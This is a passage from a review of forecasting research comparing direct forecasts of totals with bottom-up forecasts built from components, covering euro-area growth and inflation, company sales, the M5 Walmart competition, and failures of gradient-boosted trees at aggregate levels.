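| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.51 |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, pooling is more accurate than separate equations when there are 35 periods but less accurate when there are 100. The aggregate equation is the least accurate in every row, even when all the units have the same coefficients. Judging by the bounds alone, one would have expected it to have less estimation error than the separate equations.

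For the real nowcasts, Babii and colleagues used 64 economic and financial series and sentiment indicators drawn from about 2.5 million news articles. They tested the nowcasts on 2016 to 2022, and separately on 2016 to 2019. The table gives root mean squared errors divided by that of an equation using only euro-area data. Each cell gives the ratios for nowcasts made two months before, one month before, and at the end of the quarter. The country nowcasts are combined with weights fitted to past euro-area growth.

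| Method | 2016–2022 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Euro-area growth on every country's data | 1.50, 2.14, 1.69 | 1.65, 1.05, 0.75 |
| Pooled, 19 countries | 0.66, 0.72, 0.66 | 1.64, 1.88, 2.17 |
| Pooled, each country's own past weighted separately | 0.68, 0.74, 0.67 | 1.68, 1.58, 1.84 |
| Separate equations, 19 countries | 0.80, 1.05, 0.84 | 0.88, 0.55, 0.74 |
| Pooled, four largest countries | 0.70, 0.87, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.98, 0.82 |

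Pooling all 19 countries reduced the error by 28% to 34% over the full period, but this result almost entirely reflects the pandemic and its aftermath. The euro-area equation's root mean squared error was about 0.2 before 2020 and between 3.4 and 5.0 over the full period, so the quarters from 2020 onwards account for more than 99% of its squared error.

Before the pandemic, pooling the 19 countries raised the error by 64% to 117%, while separate equations reduced it by 12% to 45%. This fits the trade-off if differences among countries were large relative to the small movements in growth at the time. For example, the pooled equation has a single constant, which makes it hard to allow for Ireland growing faster on average than Italy. Pooling only France, Germany, Italy and Spain reduced the error in those years, perhaps because these countries were more alike.

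Babii and colleagues attribute the gains from including small countries partly to better estimates from more data and partly to timely information. For example, Belgium publishes good business surveys early, and its economy is closely tied to those of France and Germany. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the countries were weighted. Before the pandemic, forecasts from separate equations made two months before the end of the quarter had a relative error of 0.88 with fitted weights, 1.04 with weights based on each country's output, and 5.98 with weights based on the size of each country's latest growth rate.

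Averaging nowcasts from three of the models reduced the error by 17% to 31% at every horizon in both periods. Babii and colleagues chose those models partly because each had performed well in some part of the same data, so a forecaster choosing models in advance might have gained less.

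## Forecast comparisons for inflation and national output

Inflation and national output are well suited to comparing the two methods because statistical offices publish long histories of both the totals and their parts. In an out-of-sample comparison, an economist estimates each model on the data up to some date, makes a forecast, adds the next observation and repeats. Each forecast therefore comes from a model estimated without the outcome it predicts. Most studies report one method's MSE divided by another's, so a ratio of 0.9 means the first method's MSE is 10% lower.

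### Countries as components

In a 1990 study of American gross national product, Ray Fair and Robert Shiller used a simple bottom-up method called "autoregressive components", which predicts each component from its own past values and adds up the results. To compare two models, they regressed actual growth on both models' forecasts together. If both coefficients are clearly above zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks, even if one has a much higher mean squared error. The regression therefore shows whether a component forecast is worth adding to a direct one, which an error ratio does not.

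Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2000), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Euro Area*, applied the autoregressive components method to the eleven original members of the euro area. Their data cover 1982 to 1997, and their forecasts cover 1993 to mid-1997. Each quarterly equation related a variable to its two most recent values. They estimated one equation for the euro-area total and one for each country, and weighted the country forecasts by share of GDP. The table gives the MSE of the bottom-up forecast divided by that of the direct forecast.

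| Horizon | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production | GDP (seven countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Two quarters | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Four quarters | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

The bottom-up forecast was more accurate in ten of the twelve cases, but the cases are far from independent because all three horizons cover the same few years. Marcellino and colleagues warn that each series provides only 17 forecasts at the one-quarter horizon, 8 non-overlapping forecasts at two quarters, and 4 at four quarters.

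A rough calculation shows how little such samples can settle. Suppose two methods are equally good, their errors are normally distributed, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. With n independent forecasts, the standard error of the MSE ratio is about

2√[(1 − ρ²)/n]

If both methods miss most of the same events, so that ρ is 0.9, the standard error is 0.21 with 17 forecasts, 0.31 with 8 and 0.44 with 4. Even the ratio of 0.60 for unemployment is then less than one standard error from 1. Detecting a 5% difference at two standard errors would take about 1,200 independent forecasts, or 300 years of quarterly data. If ρ were 0.98, it would still take about 60 years.

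The full sample gives firmer evidence that the countries differed. Marcellino and colleagues tested three larger models for equal coefficients across countries and rejected equality in eleven of twelve cases. The exception was the inflation equation of a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts inflation from past inflation, unemployment and industrial production. Yet using country equations helped most in forecasting inflation with the VAR. The bottom-up forecast had 87% of the direct VAR's MSE one quarter ahead, 36% two quarters ahead and 27% four quarters ahead. Failing to reject equal coefficients is therefore a poor reason to forecast from totals, at least when each country has only a short history.

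However, the direct VAR was a weak benchmark. Four quarters ahead, its MSE for inflation was more than four times that of the direct autoregression. The choice of benchmark can even determine whether country data appear to help. For GDP growth over four quarters, country data reduced the MSE by 27% when VARs were compared but raised it by 9% when autoregressions were compared. Both VARs had more than four times the MSE of the direct autoregression, so the 27% reduction was of no use to a forecaster who could choose the simpler model. GDP growth was also unusually steady in the test years. One quarter ahead, the direct autoregression's typical error was 0.33 percentage points, about half what its fit to the full sample implied.

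For unemployment and industrial production, the advantage of using component data grew with the forecast horizon, although in theory it should fade if the series return to a fixed level. Marcellino and colleagues modelled unemployment as a series that does not return to a fixed level, in which case the advantage can last. Chance could also explain the result, because there were only four separate forecasts at the longest horizon.

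### Adding the total to each country's equation

Grunfeld and Griliches argued that micro equations perform poorly because they omit the aggregate variable. Marcellino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the two latest values of the euro-area variable to each country's autoregression, but this made the bottom-up forecast worse in all twelve cases. For GDP growth over four quarters, its MSE rose from 1.09 to 1.72 times that of the direct forecast.

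Zellner and Tobias (1998), in *A Note on Aggregation, Disaggregation and Forecasting Performance*, found the opposite for annual growth in 18 industrialised countries. They compared three methods of forecasting the median growth rate. The direct method related median growth to its three previous values and to the previous year's median growth in money and stock prices. The second method forecast each country's growth from an equation with the same coefficients for every country, then took the median of the 18 forecasts. The equation included the country's past growth, money and stock prices, and median stock-price growth. The third method added the current year's median growth to the country equations, using the direct forecast in place of the unknown figure. The table shows root mean squared errors one year ahead, in percentage points.

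| Method | 1974–84 | 1981–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Country equations | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Country equations with median growth | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Adding median growth turned the country equations from the least accurate method into the most accurate. Their MSE was 37% lower than the direct method's in the earlier period and 26% lower in the later one. They were also best at predicting whether growth was about to turn up or down, with nine correct forecasts out of twelve. The direct method had eight, and the country equations without median growth had six.

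The different designs may explain why the same remedy failed in the euro area. Marcellino and colleagues estimated two extra coefficients for every country from about a decade of quarterly data. Zellner and Tobias estimated a single extra coefficient from all 18 countries together, for the effect of growth elsewhere in the same year rather than in earlier periods. Forecasters can use a shared influence more easily if they can assume it affects every country alike.

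Zellner and Tobias had only 11 forecasts in one period and 15 in the other, with four years in common. The ranking of the two weaker methods is uncertain, since the country equations without median growth had a slightly lower average absolute error than the direct method in 1981–95. Also, a huge error for one country may leave the median unchanged, but it would affect a total unless other errors offset it. Their results therefore support adding an aggregate variable to component equations more clearly than they support bottom-up forecasts of totals.

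### Two ways to divide German GDP

GDP can be divided by production, into the value added of industries such as manufacturing and construction, or by demand, into consumption, investment and trade. Drechsel and Scheufele (2013), in *Bottom-up or Direct?*, compared forecasts built from each division with a direct forecast of German GDP growth. They used only the indicators that would have been available to a forecaster at each date. Their equations related quarterly growth to monthly indicators without first averaging the months, and they combined the forecasts from many such equations.

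According to the version published in 2018, the direct forecast performed relatively well, and building a forecast from components seemed to work better on the production side than on the demand side. This direct forecast was harder to beat than one based only on past GDP. Surveys and industrial indicators often cover the whole economy, so a direct equation can use them as easily as a component equation can. The demand side may do worse because some of its components, such as changes in inventories, have few good monthly indicators.

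A forecaster can use both divisions. Pinkwart (2018), at Germany's central bank, forecast GDP from both sides and found that combining the forecasts substantially improved accuracy, especially at short horizons. If the two forecasts' errors have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the average of the forecasts has (1 + ρ)/2 times the MSE of either. Averaging therefore reduces the MSE by 20% when ρ is 0.6, but by only 2.5% when ρ is 0.95. The correlation is likely to rise with the horizon, because an unexpected recession months away will make both forecasts too high. That would explain Pinkwart's larger gains at short horizons.

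### Euro-area inflation a year ahead

Hubrich (2004), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, compared direct forecasts of consumer prices with combined forecasts of their components. She used models of each series alone and models of several series together, chose them by several procedures, and tested them at different horizons. Hendry and Hubrich report that adding up the component forecasts did not necessarily improve forecasts of annual inflation twelve months ahead.

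The forecast horizon matters partly because of how annual inflation is calculated. Eleven of the twelve monthly price changes that make up the annual rate are already published when a forecast is made one month ahead, but none are when it is made twelve months ahead. The error in the longer forecast therefore includes a year of surprises in oil prices, exchange rates and taxes, which neither aggregate nor disaggregate methods can foresee.

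Suppose the surprises that both methods miss have a variance of 1 each month and are independent from month to month. Each method's own errors add a variance of 0.8 for the bottom-up forecast and 1 for the direct forecast. One month ahead, the MSE ratio is 1.8/2, or 0.90. Over twelve months the variance of the shared surprises adds up to 12, so if the methods' own errors stay the same size, the ratio is 12.8/13, or 0.98. The bottom-up forecast's MSE is still lower by 0.2, but that is now a much smaller share of the total.

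Shared surprises can also put the bottom-up forecast at a disadvantage. Suppose a rise in energy prices adds 1 percentage point to food inflation and 0.5 points each to services and industrial goods inflation over the following year. With the euro-area weights for 2026, this adds about 0.55 points to headline inflation. A forecaster who predicts each component only from its own past will miss all of it, and the errors will have the same sign. The omission barely affects the forecast one month ahead, because little of the increase has happened by then. At twelve months, a direct model may do better if past jumps in headline inflation usually came from energy and spread in this way, but it will do worse if the latest jump came from something temporary, such as a bad harvest.

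This suggests modelling the components together. *Econometric modelling for short-term inflation forecasting in the euro area* did so and reached a more favourable conclusion than Hubrich. Its component models allowed for cointegration among the price series and improved forecasts of the total. However, the number of possible links soon exceeds what the data can support, so a common compromise is to divide the components into blocks and allow links only within each block.

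Using finer categories does not remove the forecast errors that components share. If equally weighted components have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, the error variance of their average is 0.28 with 5 components, 0.18 with 12 and 0.11 with 100, and it cannot fall below 0.1. Most of the benefit from cancelling errors comes from the first dozen components. Beyond that, finer data help only if they improve the component forecasts or provide information about the shared errors. Narrow categories also tend to be harder to predict. *BiHRNN* (2025), which applies a neural network to price data at different levels of aggregation, notes that specific categories and regions often have more missing figures and more volatile prices than broad indices.

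### Detailed prices and machine learning

Recent inflation studies use much more detailed data. Most of them put it into a model that predicts headline inflation directly, and no longer add up component forecasts.

Studies that forecast inflation from detailed price data have had mixed results. Nason and Palasciano (2025), in *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR*, describe a study by Andreas Joseph and colleagues (2024) that forecast British inflation from the prices of individual items. In that study, only methods that shrink the coefficients towards zero significantly beat simple benchmarks, and only in some periods. Nason and Palasciano also describe studies of the United States and Brazil in which machine learning on detailed price series beat traditional benchmarks.

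Their own method limits how many series can influence each other. They used annual inflation rates for 114 British series, including the headline index, and generated random networks in which any two series had about a 3% chance of being linked, so each series had three or four neighbours on average. They modelled each series using its own past values and the average of its neighbours' past values. Every month they selected the networks that had forecast best and used them to predict headline inflation up to twelve months ahead.

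These forecasts were more accurate than those from standard models of headline inflation alone at every horizon, especially the longer ones. They also beat the Bank of England's published forecasts four to six months ahead. Averaging several networks and models gave the best results. Component data helped when the model picked out a few informative series. Networks with many links did poorly and lost much of this benefit because they averaged many price series, which produces something close to headline inflation and adds little new information.

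Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used the prices of individual products. British statisticians collect around 90,000 prices in a typical month, such as that of a large white loaf in a particular shop. Because products come and go, most have no long price history to model, so Chen and colleagues summarised the month's price changes in each of 11 broad categories. They measured the share of prices that stayed the same, the average size of the changes and how widely the changes were spread. They fed these figures into gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many simple decision rules, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

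Disaggregate data may improve inflation forecasts because the same inflation rate can arise in different ways. Prices may rise by 1% on average in a month because every shop raises its prices by 1%, or because a tenth of shops raise theirs by 10% and the rest have yet to react. More increases are likely to follow in the second case. In some economic models, this distinction helps forecasts only when shocks are large, because when shocks are small, past aggregate data already contain the useful information.

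Chen and colleagues forecast monthly inflation from 1 to 24 months ahead. Their main benchmark was a seasonal model of headline inflation alone, tuned in the same way as the trees. A second set of trees used 36 macroeconomic series, such as wages and energy prices. They also combined all three forecasts, giving more weight to whichever had recently done best.

| Comparison | Before 2020 | After 2020 |
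|---|---|---|
| Price-tag forecast against headline model | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at nearly all horizons, most of all at long ones |
| Combination of three against headline model | About equally accurate | Better at all 24 horizons |
| Combination with price tags against combination without | No gain | Significant gain |

The last comparison is the most informative about component data. The price-tag forecast differs from the headline model in both data and method, so any greater accuracy could be due to the trees. Removing the price tags from the combination while keeping the macroeconomic trees made its forecasts less accurate after 2020.

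A conventional test of average accuracy over the whole sample could miss an occasional benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore searched every period of up to 12 months, at every forecast horizon, for the one in which the price-tag forecast beat its rival by the most. Because one of so many periods is likely to look impressive by luck, they compared that margin with the largest margins in simulated data where neither forecast had a systematic advantage. The test supported including the price-tag forecast in the combination.

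It is less clear why the price tags helped. The gains after 2020 came from the size of the price changes, both typical and extreme, and from indicators for the month of the year, which are not price data. The share of prices that changed contributed essentially nothing, although the example of shops that have yet to react gives a reason to look at it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the price tags reflected shocks to particular products or firms that macroeconomic series did not capture.

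Machine learning alone did not prevent poor forecasts during the inflation surge. Medeiros and colleagues found in 2021 that random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, improved forecasts of American inflation made from large macroeconomic datasets. But *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) describes a later replication in which the same method forecast poorly in 2020–2022. A random forest predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot forecast inflation higher than any in the data used to build it.

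The British evidence after 2020 also comes from a single surge in inflation. The data end in 2024, so they allow only about two separate forecasts 24 months ahead, and price tags seemed to help most at such long horizons. The advantage of Babii and colleagues' pooled nowcasts of euro-area growth likewise arose in the years from 2020 onwards. In calm conditions, a well-tuned model of headline inflation remains hard to beat. Keeping the price-tag forecast in a combination is a reasonable hedge, since in Chen and colleagues' work it reduced accuracy only slightly before 2020, when its weight was low, and helped once inflation became volatile. The weights adjust with a delay, however, because the error of a forecast made 24 months ahead is known only two years later, and the weight on the price-tag forecast did not peak until 2023.

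## Forecast comparisons for companies, products and local demand

Companies usually need forecasts of the components as well as the total. *The Sum and Its Parts*, a study of how people forecast by judgement, gives the example of a retailer that needs a forecast for each store to manage the store's stock, and a regional forecast to manage its distribution centre. Chen and Boylan's *The effect of correlation between demands on hierarchical forecasting* cites a 1992 estimate that organisations quite commonly have more than 10,000 series to forecast.

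In top-down forecasting, a company forecasts one total and divides it among its products, which saves most of the work of forecasting each product separately. It is an alternative to bottom-up forecasting for predicting both the total and the individual products.

### Dividing a total into shares

Gross and Sohl (1990), in *Disaggregation Methods to Expedite Product Line Forecasting*, looked for ways to divide a product line's forecast among closely related products. According to *Forecasting hierarchical time series in supply chains* (Mircetic, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2022), Gross and Sohl tried 21 schemes, including averages of past shares and shares from earlier periods, and recommended two: the average of the product's past shares, and the product's average sales divided by the company's average sales. Most companies that forecast top-down still use one of these two.

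In 2008 Chen, Yang and Hsia proposed choosing the share that would have fitted the product's past sales with the smallest squared error. If yⱼₜ is product j's sales in period t and Yₜ is total sales, this is

least-squares share: ΣyⱼₜYₜ/ΣYₜ²

All three methods give a weighted average of the past shares. The weights are equal when the company averages the shares, proportional to total sales when it divides one average by the other, and proportional to the square of total sales when it uses least squares. In the earlier example of a product that sold 10 of 100 units and then 60 of 200, the methods give 20%, 23% and 26% respectively. In a growing company, the years with the highest sales are also the most recent, so the least-squares estimate adjusts fastest when a product's share is rising.

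Even so, any average of past shares lags behind a share that keeps rising. Setting the shares from separate product forecasts, as Gene Fliedner proposed in 2001, avoids this lag but saves little work, since the company still has to forecast every product.

The shares often matter more than the forecast of the total. Suppose a company sells about 1,000 units a month and forecasts this total with a typical error of 50. One product normally accounts for 10% of sales, but it departs from that share by a typical 12 units. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the MSE of the top-down forecast for the product is

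(0.1 × 50)² + 12² = 169

The typical error is therefore 13 units, and a perfect forecast of the total would reduce it only to 12. The company should forecast the product separately if it can do so with a typical error below 13.

A product's sales may be difficult to forecast from its own history if that history is noisy. Suppose ten products share a common level of demand, which changes each month by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. Each product's sales also contain independent monthly noise with a variance of 1. If the company uses each product's sales this month as its forecast for next month, the error includes the change in the level and the noise from both months, so its variance is 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1. If the company instead uses a tenth of this month's total as the forecast for each product, most of this month's noise averages out, and the variance falls to 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

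Top-down forecasting loses this advantage for any product whose normal sales differ from a tenth of the total by more than about 0.95 units, because the square of that difference adds to the MSE. Both methods give the same forecast of total sales, since the ten products' sales this month add up to this month's total. This is true of any method that applies the same fixed weights to every series' past values, so the choice between top-down and bottom-up then affects only the product forecasts.

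### The arguments for each method

In *Aggregation and Proration in Forecasting* (1979), Shlifer and Wolff derived conditions under which adding up forecasts for market segments is better than forecasting the whole market, and separate conditions under which forecasting a segment directly is better than giving it a share of the market forecast. They extended both comparisons to several periods ahead. Hyndman and colleagues summarise the result as favouring the bottom-up method under some conditions on the hierarchy's structure and the forecast horizon.

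Schwarzkopf, Tersine and Morris raised two objections to top-down forecasting in *Top-down versus bottom-up forecasting strategies* (1988). First, a model of the total may not describe any of the products. If one product is growing and another is shrinking, their total may look flat, and a top-down forecast with fixed shares will be too low for the first and too high for the second. Second, the total may not be more stable than its components, because if demand for the products is positively correlated, the covariances add to the variance of the total.

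They concluded that the bottom-up method is better unless data on individual products are missing or unreliable. New products have little history, for example, and staff may record sales under the wrong product, the kind of error that Aigner and Goldfeld studied.

Several textbooks and handbooks of the 1980s recommended the top-down method. Chen and Boylan name Muir, McLeavey and Narasimhan, and Fogarty and Hoffmann, who all argued that aggregate data are more stable and so produce better forecasts. Hyndman and colleagues also list a 1995 book by Narasimhan and co-authors in support of the method. Stability alone is a weak argument, because noise cancels in much the same way when a company adds up its product forecasts. A stable total also does little to help predict a product whose share is changing. The argument is stronger when the product histories are too noisy or too short to support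 separate models, as in the example of the ten products.

Fliedner also favoured aggregate data in *An investigation of aggregate variable time series forecast strategies* (1999), when IBM and other firms were selling software that forecast both products and product families. He concluded that aggregate data give more accurate forecasts of the total. That could be true even if Schwarzkopf and his co-authors were right that top-down forecasts of individual products are often poor. Hyndman and colleagues also prove that splitting a total into fixed shares generally gives biased forecasts.

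Researchers also disagreed about correlation. Schwarzkopf and his co-authors thought negative correlation favoured the top-down method, while George Duncan and colleagues argued that forecasters should group products with positive correlation. Chen and Boylan explain that these arguments concern different things. Negative correlation between the random parts of demand makes the total less noisy. But grouping also works better when products follow the same pattern, and such products tend to rise and fall together. A correlation between raw sales figures combines both effects, and it may reflect only two upward trends. A company should therefore check whether its products follow similar patterns before looking at how their random movements are correlated.

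Products in a group may have different sales levels and trends but the same summer peak, so Chen and Boylan suggest estimating the seasonal pattern from the whole group and each product's level from its own history. They simulated pairs of products in which the season adds the same number of units to the sales of both. When the products' random errors had a correlation of −0.9, the group estimate was better than the individual one for 60% of the series. With no correlation it was better for 54%, and at 0.6 or above the two methods did equally well. In groups of 4 to 64 such products, the group estimate was always better. Real products share a seasonal pattern only approximately, so these figures are probably close to the best a company could expect.

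### Company sales and earnings

In the 1960s and 1970s American companies began to report sales and profits for each line of business, and accounting researchers asked whether investors could use the figures to make better forecasts. Roberts (1987), in *Geographical Segment Disclosures*, reviews this work. William Kinney made the first such test in 1971, with earnings forecasts for 24 companies in 1968 and 1969. He compared four methods:

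| Method | Data on segments |
|---|---|
| Company earnings grow at the forecast rate of gross national product (GNP) | None |
| Company earnings follow their past trend | None |
| Each segment's sales grow with its industry, multiplied by the company's profit margin | Sales |
| Each segment's sales grow with its industry, multiplied by the segment's own margin | Sales and profits |

The method that used segment sales and profits was significantly more accurate than the two that used no segment data. It was also more accurate than the method that used segment sales alone, but not significantly. Roberts thought the test was too weak to generalise from. The 24 companies had all chosen to publish segment figures, Kinney seemed to have picked the company-level methods arbitrarily, and all four methods gave forecasts that were too low on average.

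Daniel Collins improved the design in 1976. He forecast sales and earnings for 1968 to 1970 for a random sample of 96 companies that had to report segment figures to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He compared the segment methods with seven company-level methods, including a linear trend and the rule that next year will be the same as this year. For sales, the segment method had a significantly lower average absolute error than every company-level method except the one based on GNP. For earnings, both segment methods were significantly better than all seven. Using each segment's own profit margin instead of the company's again made little difference.

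These results favour component data, but the segment methods also used forecasts of each industry's sales, which the company-level methods lacked. A company that makes both cars and refrigerators has no single industry growth rate, so an investor needs its segment figures to use industry forecasts. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the industry forecasts and how much from the companies' own segment histories.

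Later studies suggest that the industry forecasts mattered a great deal. Some researchers combined single-industry companies on paper into imaginary multi-segment companies, which avoids the arbitrary way that real companies divide shared costs. *Further Evidence on the Usefulness of Simulated Mergers* applied Kinney's and Collins's methods to 48 single-industry firms, combined in groups of two to five, and got the same overall results. When researchers forecast earnings from past earnings alone, the results were mixed. Amir Barnea and Josef Lakonishok created ten two-segment companies by merging firms on paper, and the segment forecasts were more accurate for only three. In Peter Silhan's 1982 study of quarterly earnings, the better method depended on the measure of error, but his 1983 study of 60 merged companies favoured segment data.

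Barnea and Lakonishok also showed that segment forecasts have an advantage when forecast errors are less correlated across segments than earnings are, because adding the segments together then cancels more of the error than of the variation in earnings. Only four of their ten companies met this condition.

Roberts's own study used outside forecasts that fit the components badly. She forecast sales and earnings for 109 British multinationals from 1981 to 1983, with regions of the world as the segments, and assumed that sales in each region would grow with the national output of its countries. These sales forecasts were significantly worse than forecasts from company totals, possibly because a company's sales follow its industry more closely than a country's whole economy. For earnings, however, forecasts based on each region's past earnings beat the best company-level method in most comparisons.

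### Telephones and pairs of products

A telephone company needs to know where demand will grow, and by how much, to decide where to install equipment. Dunn, Williams and Spivey (1971), in *Analysis and Prediction of Telephone Demand in Local Geographical Areas*, forecast the number of main telephones in three metropolitan areas of Michigan. They used the areas' past figures and two series related to new household formation, though they found suitable local data very hard to obtain. Dunn, Williams and DeChaine (1976) compared top-down forecasts of telephone demand with forecasts made by adding up lower-level ones, and Hyndman and colleagues report that the added-up forecasts were more accurate.

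Byron Dangerfield and John Morris ran a broader test in 1992. They paired series from the M-competition, an early contest between forecasting methods, and treated each pair as a family of two products. Bottom-up forecasts were more accurate, especially when the two series were highly correlated. This agrees with Schwarzkopf and his co-authors, since positive correlation makes the total less stable. But the pairs were artificial, and real products in one family often share a seasonal pattern or take customers from each other, both of which would help the top-down method.

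Gordon, Morris and Dangerfield, in *Top-Down or Bottom-Up*, again found the bottom-up method better for statistical forecasts, but added that the top-down method works well when the products in a family have equal sales. Suppose a company overestimates one product's share of total sales by 2 percentage points and underestimates another's by the same amount. If each product accounts for half of the total, both forecasts are wrong by 4%. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, the errors are about 2% and 20%.

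They also found that carefully specified statistical models forecast better than human judgement. *The Sum and Its Parts* identifies two weaknesses of judgement that affect the choice of level. People make random errors, and they fail to use the correlations between the components.

Mircetic and colleagues conclude from earlier research that bottom-up forecasting is clearly better than top-down when a company cares about the whole hierarchy, but that neither is clearly better for the total. In their own tests, which used simulations and data from a large European brewery, combining forecasts from different methods was more accurate and less biased than using any single method.

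### The M5 competition

The M5 competition tested forecasting methods on Walmart's daily sales in 2020. The data covered 30,490 series, each for one item in one of ten stores, and entrants had to forecast 28 days ahead. The organisers scored the forecasts at every level from the single item to the grand total. Most of the leading entrants used "global" models, in which a single model is fitted to many series together.

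The prize-winning methods forecast the individual items and added up the results. Yet they beat the organisers' benchmarks by the most on the totals, and by only a few percent on single items (Islam and Mohammed, 2026, *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*).

The way errors add up can explain this. Suppose each item's sales contain unpredictable, independent noise with a variance of 1. One method also makes an error with a variance of 0.01 that is the same for every item, and a rival's shared error has a variance of 0.04. For a single item, the MSEs are 1.01 and 1.04, a difference of 3%. For the total of 1,000 items, the noise adds 1,000 to both MSEs, but the shared errors add 10,000 and 40,000, so the better method's MSE is 73% lower.

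Shared errors also make such methods risky. In 2022 Shaohui Ma and Robert Fildes found that the leading item-level methods were unreliable for totals when the test period changed. Training a model on single items does little to correct a small error that all the items share, because that error hardly affects accuracy on any of them. The most stable method in their study was trained on the sales of 70 departments, each in one store. Partial aggregation had also worked well in Anim-Appiah's forecasts of barley acreage.

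### How the best method changes with the level

Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site jobs. They used its monthly sales to 5,779 business customers from January 2021 to July 2026 to test how much the ranking of forecasting methods depends on the level of aggregation. They focused on the company's standard method, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods for total sales six months ahead, and no other method was significantly better. For individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

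They then divided the customers into between 1 and 625 groups and forecast each group's total with the same 19 methods. They grouped customers by size in one version and at random in another. The ranks below are based on absolute error as a share of sales. The last column gives the share of size-based groups with smooth demand, meaning sales are regular in both timing and amount.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Standard method's rank, grouped by size | Standard method's rank, random groups | Smooth demand |
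|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 | 51% |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 | 50% |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 27% |

Most of the fall came with the split of customers into five groups by size, although each group still had more than a thousand. The fall was slower with random groups because each included some large customers, which made the group's sales smoother. Total sales typically move by 7% of their average in a month, while the median customer's sales move by 32%. Last year's figure is a good guide to a smooth seasonal total, but for a single customer it may reflect a large project that will not happen again.

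The exact rank for the total is uncertain because it comes from only 23 overlapping forecast periods. On another measure, the standard method fell from fifth place to 17th. But Islam and Mohammed found the same pattern in the M5 data, which they totalled by month. A similar method was the best of seven for Walmart's total sales and for store totals, but the worst for single items. In Australian tourism data, where even the most detailed series are fairly smooth, it again fell from first to last, though only one of its six rivals was significantly better for the most detailed series.

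They did not compare direct and bottom-up forecasts of the same total, so their results don't favour either approach. The results do show a weakness in comparisons that use the same type of model at both levels, as Marcellino and colleagues did with autoregressions for the euro area. A researcher who used Field Nation's standard method at both levels would get the best direct forecast but nearly the worst customer forecasts. A fairer test would use the method that had worked best at each level in the past.

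Choosing methods separately for thousands of customers may bring only a modest gain over using one good method for all of them. Field Nation's selection rule averages the three methods that have worked best for each customer. It closed 55% of the gap between always using the standard method and choosing the best method with hindsight. Using a single method closed as much as 54%.

### When a component model forecasts the total

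Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, found that a global model of a company's customers fails badly at forecasting total sales if it uses gradient-boosted trees and treats the history of the total as one more customer. Chen, Gao and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees to forecast British inflation.

A single decision tree, like the random forests that forecast American inflation poorly in 2020–2022, can't predict a value higher than the largest one it learned from. A sum of many trees has no such strict limit, but in these tests none exceeded it. If the total is g times the largest value in the component data, the forecast will be too low by at least

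1 − 1/g

With g equal to 8, that is 87.5%. The forecasts of Field Nation's total sales were 30 to 50 times too low, and the forecast of monthly Walmart sales was 496 times too low. In simulated data, much smaller gaps also led to errors of 34% when the total was 1.15 times the largest component and 59% when it was twice that component.

The failure comes from estimating a model on components and then applying it to a total, so it is not an argument against bottom-up forecasting. The M5 winners avoided the problem by adding up their item forecasts. A model fitted to the total's history also avoids it, because its training data contain values of the right size.

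Islam and Mohammed tested three fixes. The first divides each series by its average before training and multiplies the forecast by that average afterwards, a technique other researchers had already recommended. The second adds the total to the training data and gives it as much weight as all the components combined. The third predicts the change from the same month a year earlier instead of the level. The table shows average percentage errors for the total. In the "one month" columns, the model always used the latest actual figures, and in the "rolled forward" columns, it used its own forecasts as inputs for later months.

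| Method | Field Nation, one month | Field Nation, rolled forward | M5, one month | M5, rolled forward | Tourism, one month | Tourism, rolled forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Divide by each series' average | 5.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 17.9 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Add the weighted total | 15.1 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 33.6 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Predict the annual change | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

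Adding the total to the training data is the least reliable fix. If sales are growing, the model soon has to predict a total higher than any in its training data, and the errors build up as it uses its own forecasts as inputs. The result also depends on the weight given to the total. Including every level of the hierarchy without extra weights reduced the error for Australian tourism from 96% to 14%, but for M5 only from 99.7% to 69%, because one grand total had almost no influence among 30,490 item series.

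Predicting the annual change is the steadiest fix. Islam and Mohammed explain that the model adds each predicted change to an actual figure from a year earlier, so its errors don't build up. They also argue that this fix prevents the initial failure because the change doesn't depend on scale. That seems wrong, since 8% growth is far more units for Walmart than for one item. The tree still can't predict a change much larger than those in the item data. The M5 total is 113 times the largest item series, so the predicted change can hardly exceed 1% of the total, and the forecast is almost the same as last year's figure for that month.

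Islam and Mohammed acknowledge that the repaired trees generally forecast the total about as accurately as repeating last year's figures. Field Nation uses its trees only for individual customers and forecasts total sales with other methods.

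## Putting component data into the equation for the total

A forecaster can use component data without forecasting any components. Hendry and Hubrich proposed adding the components' past values to the equation for the total. For example, an equation for next month's headline inflation could include this month's energy and services inflation as well as past headline inflation.

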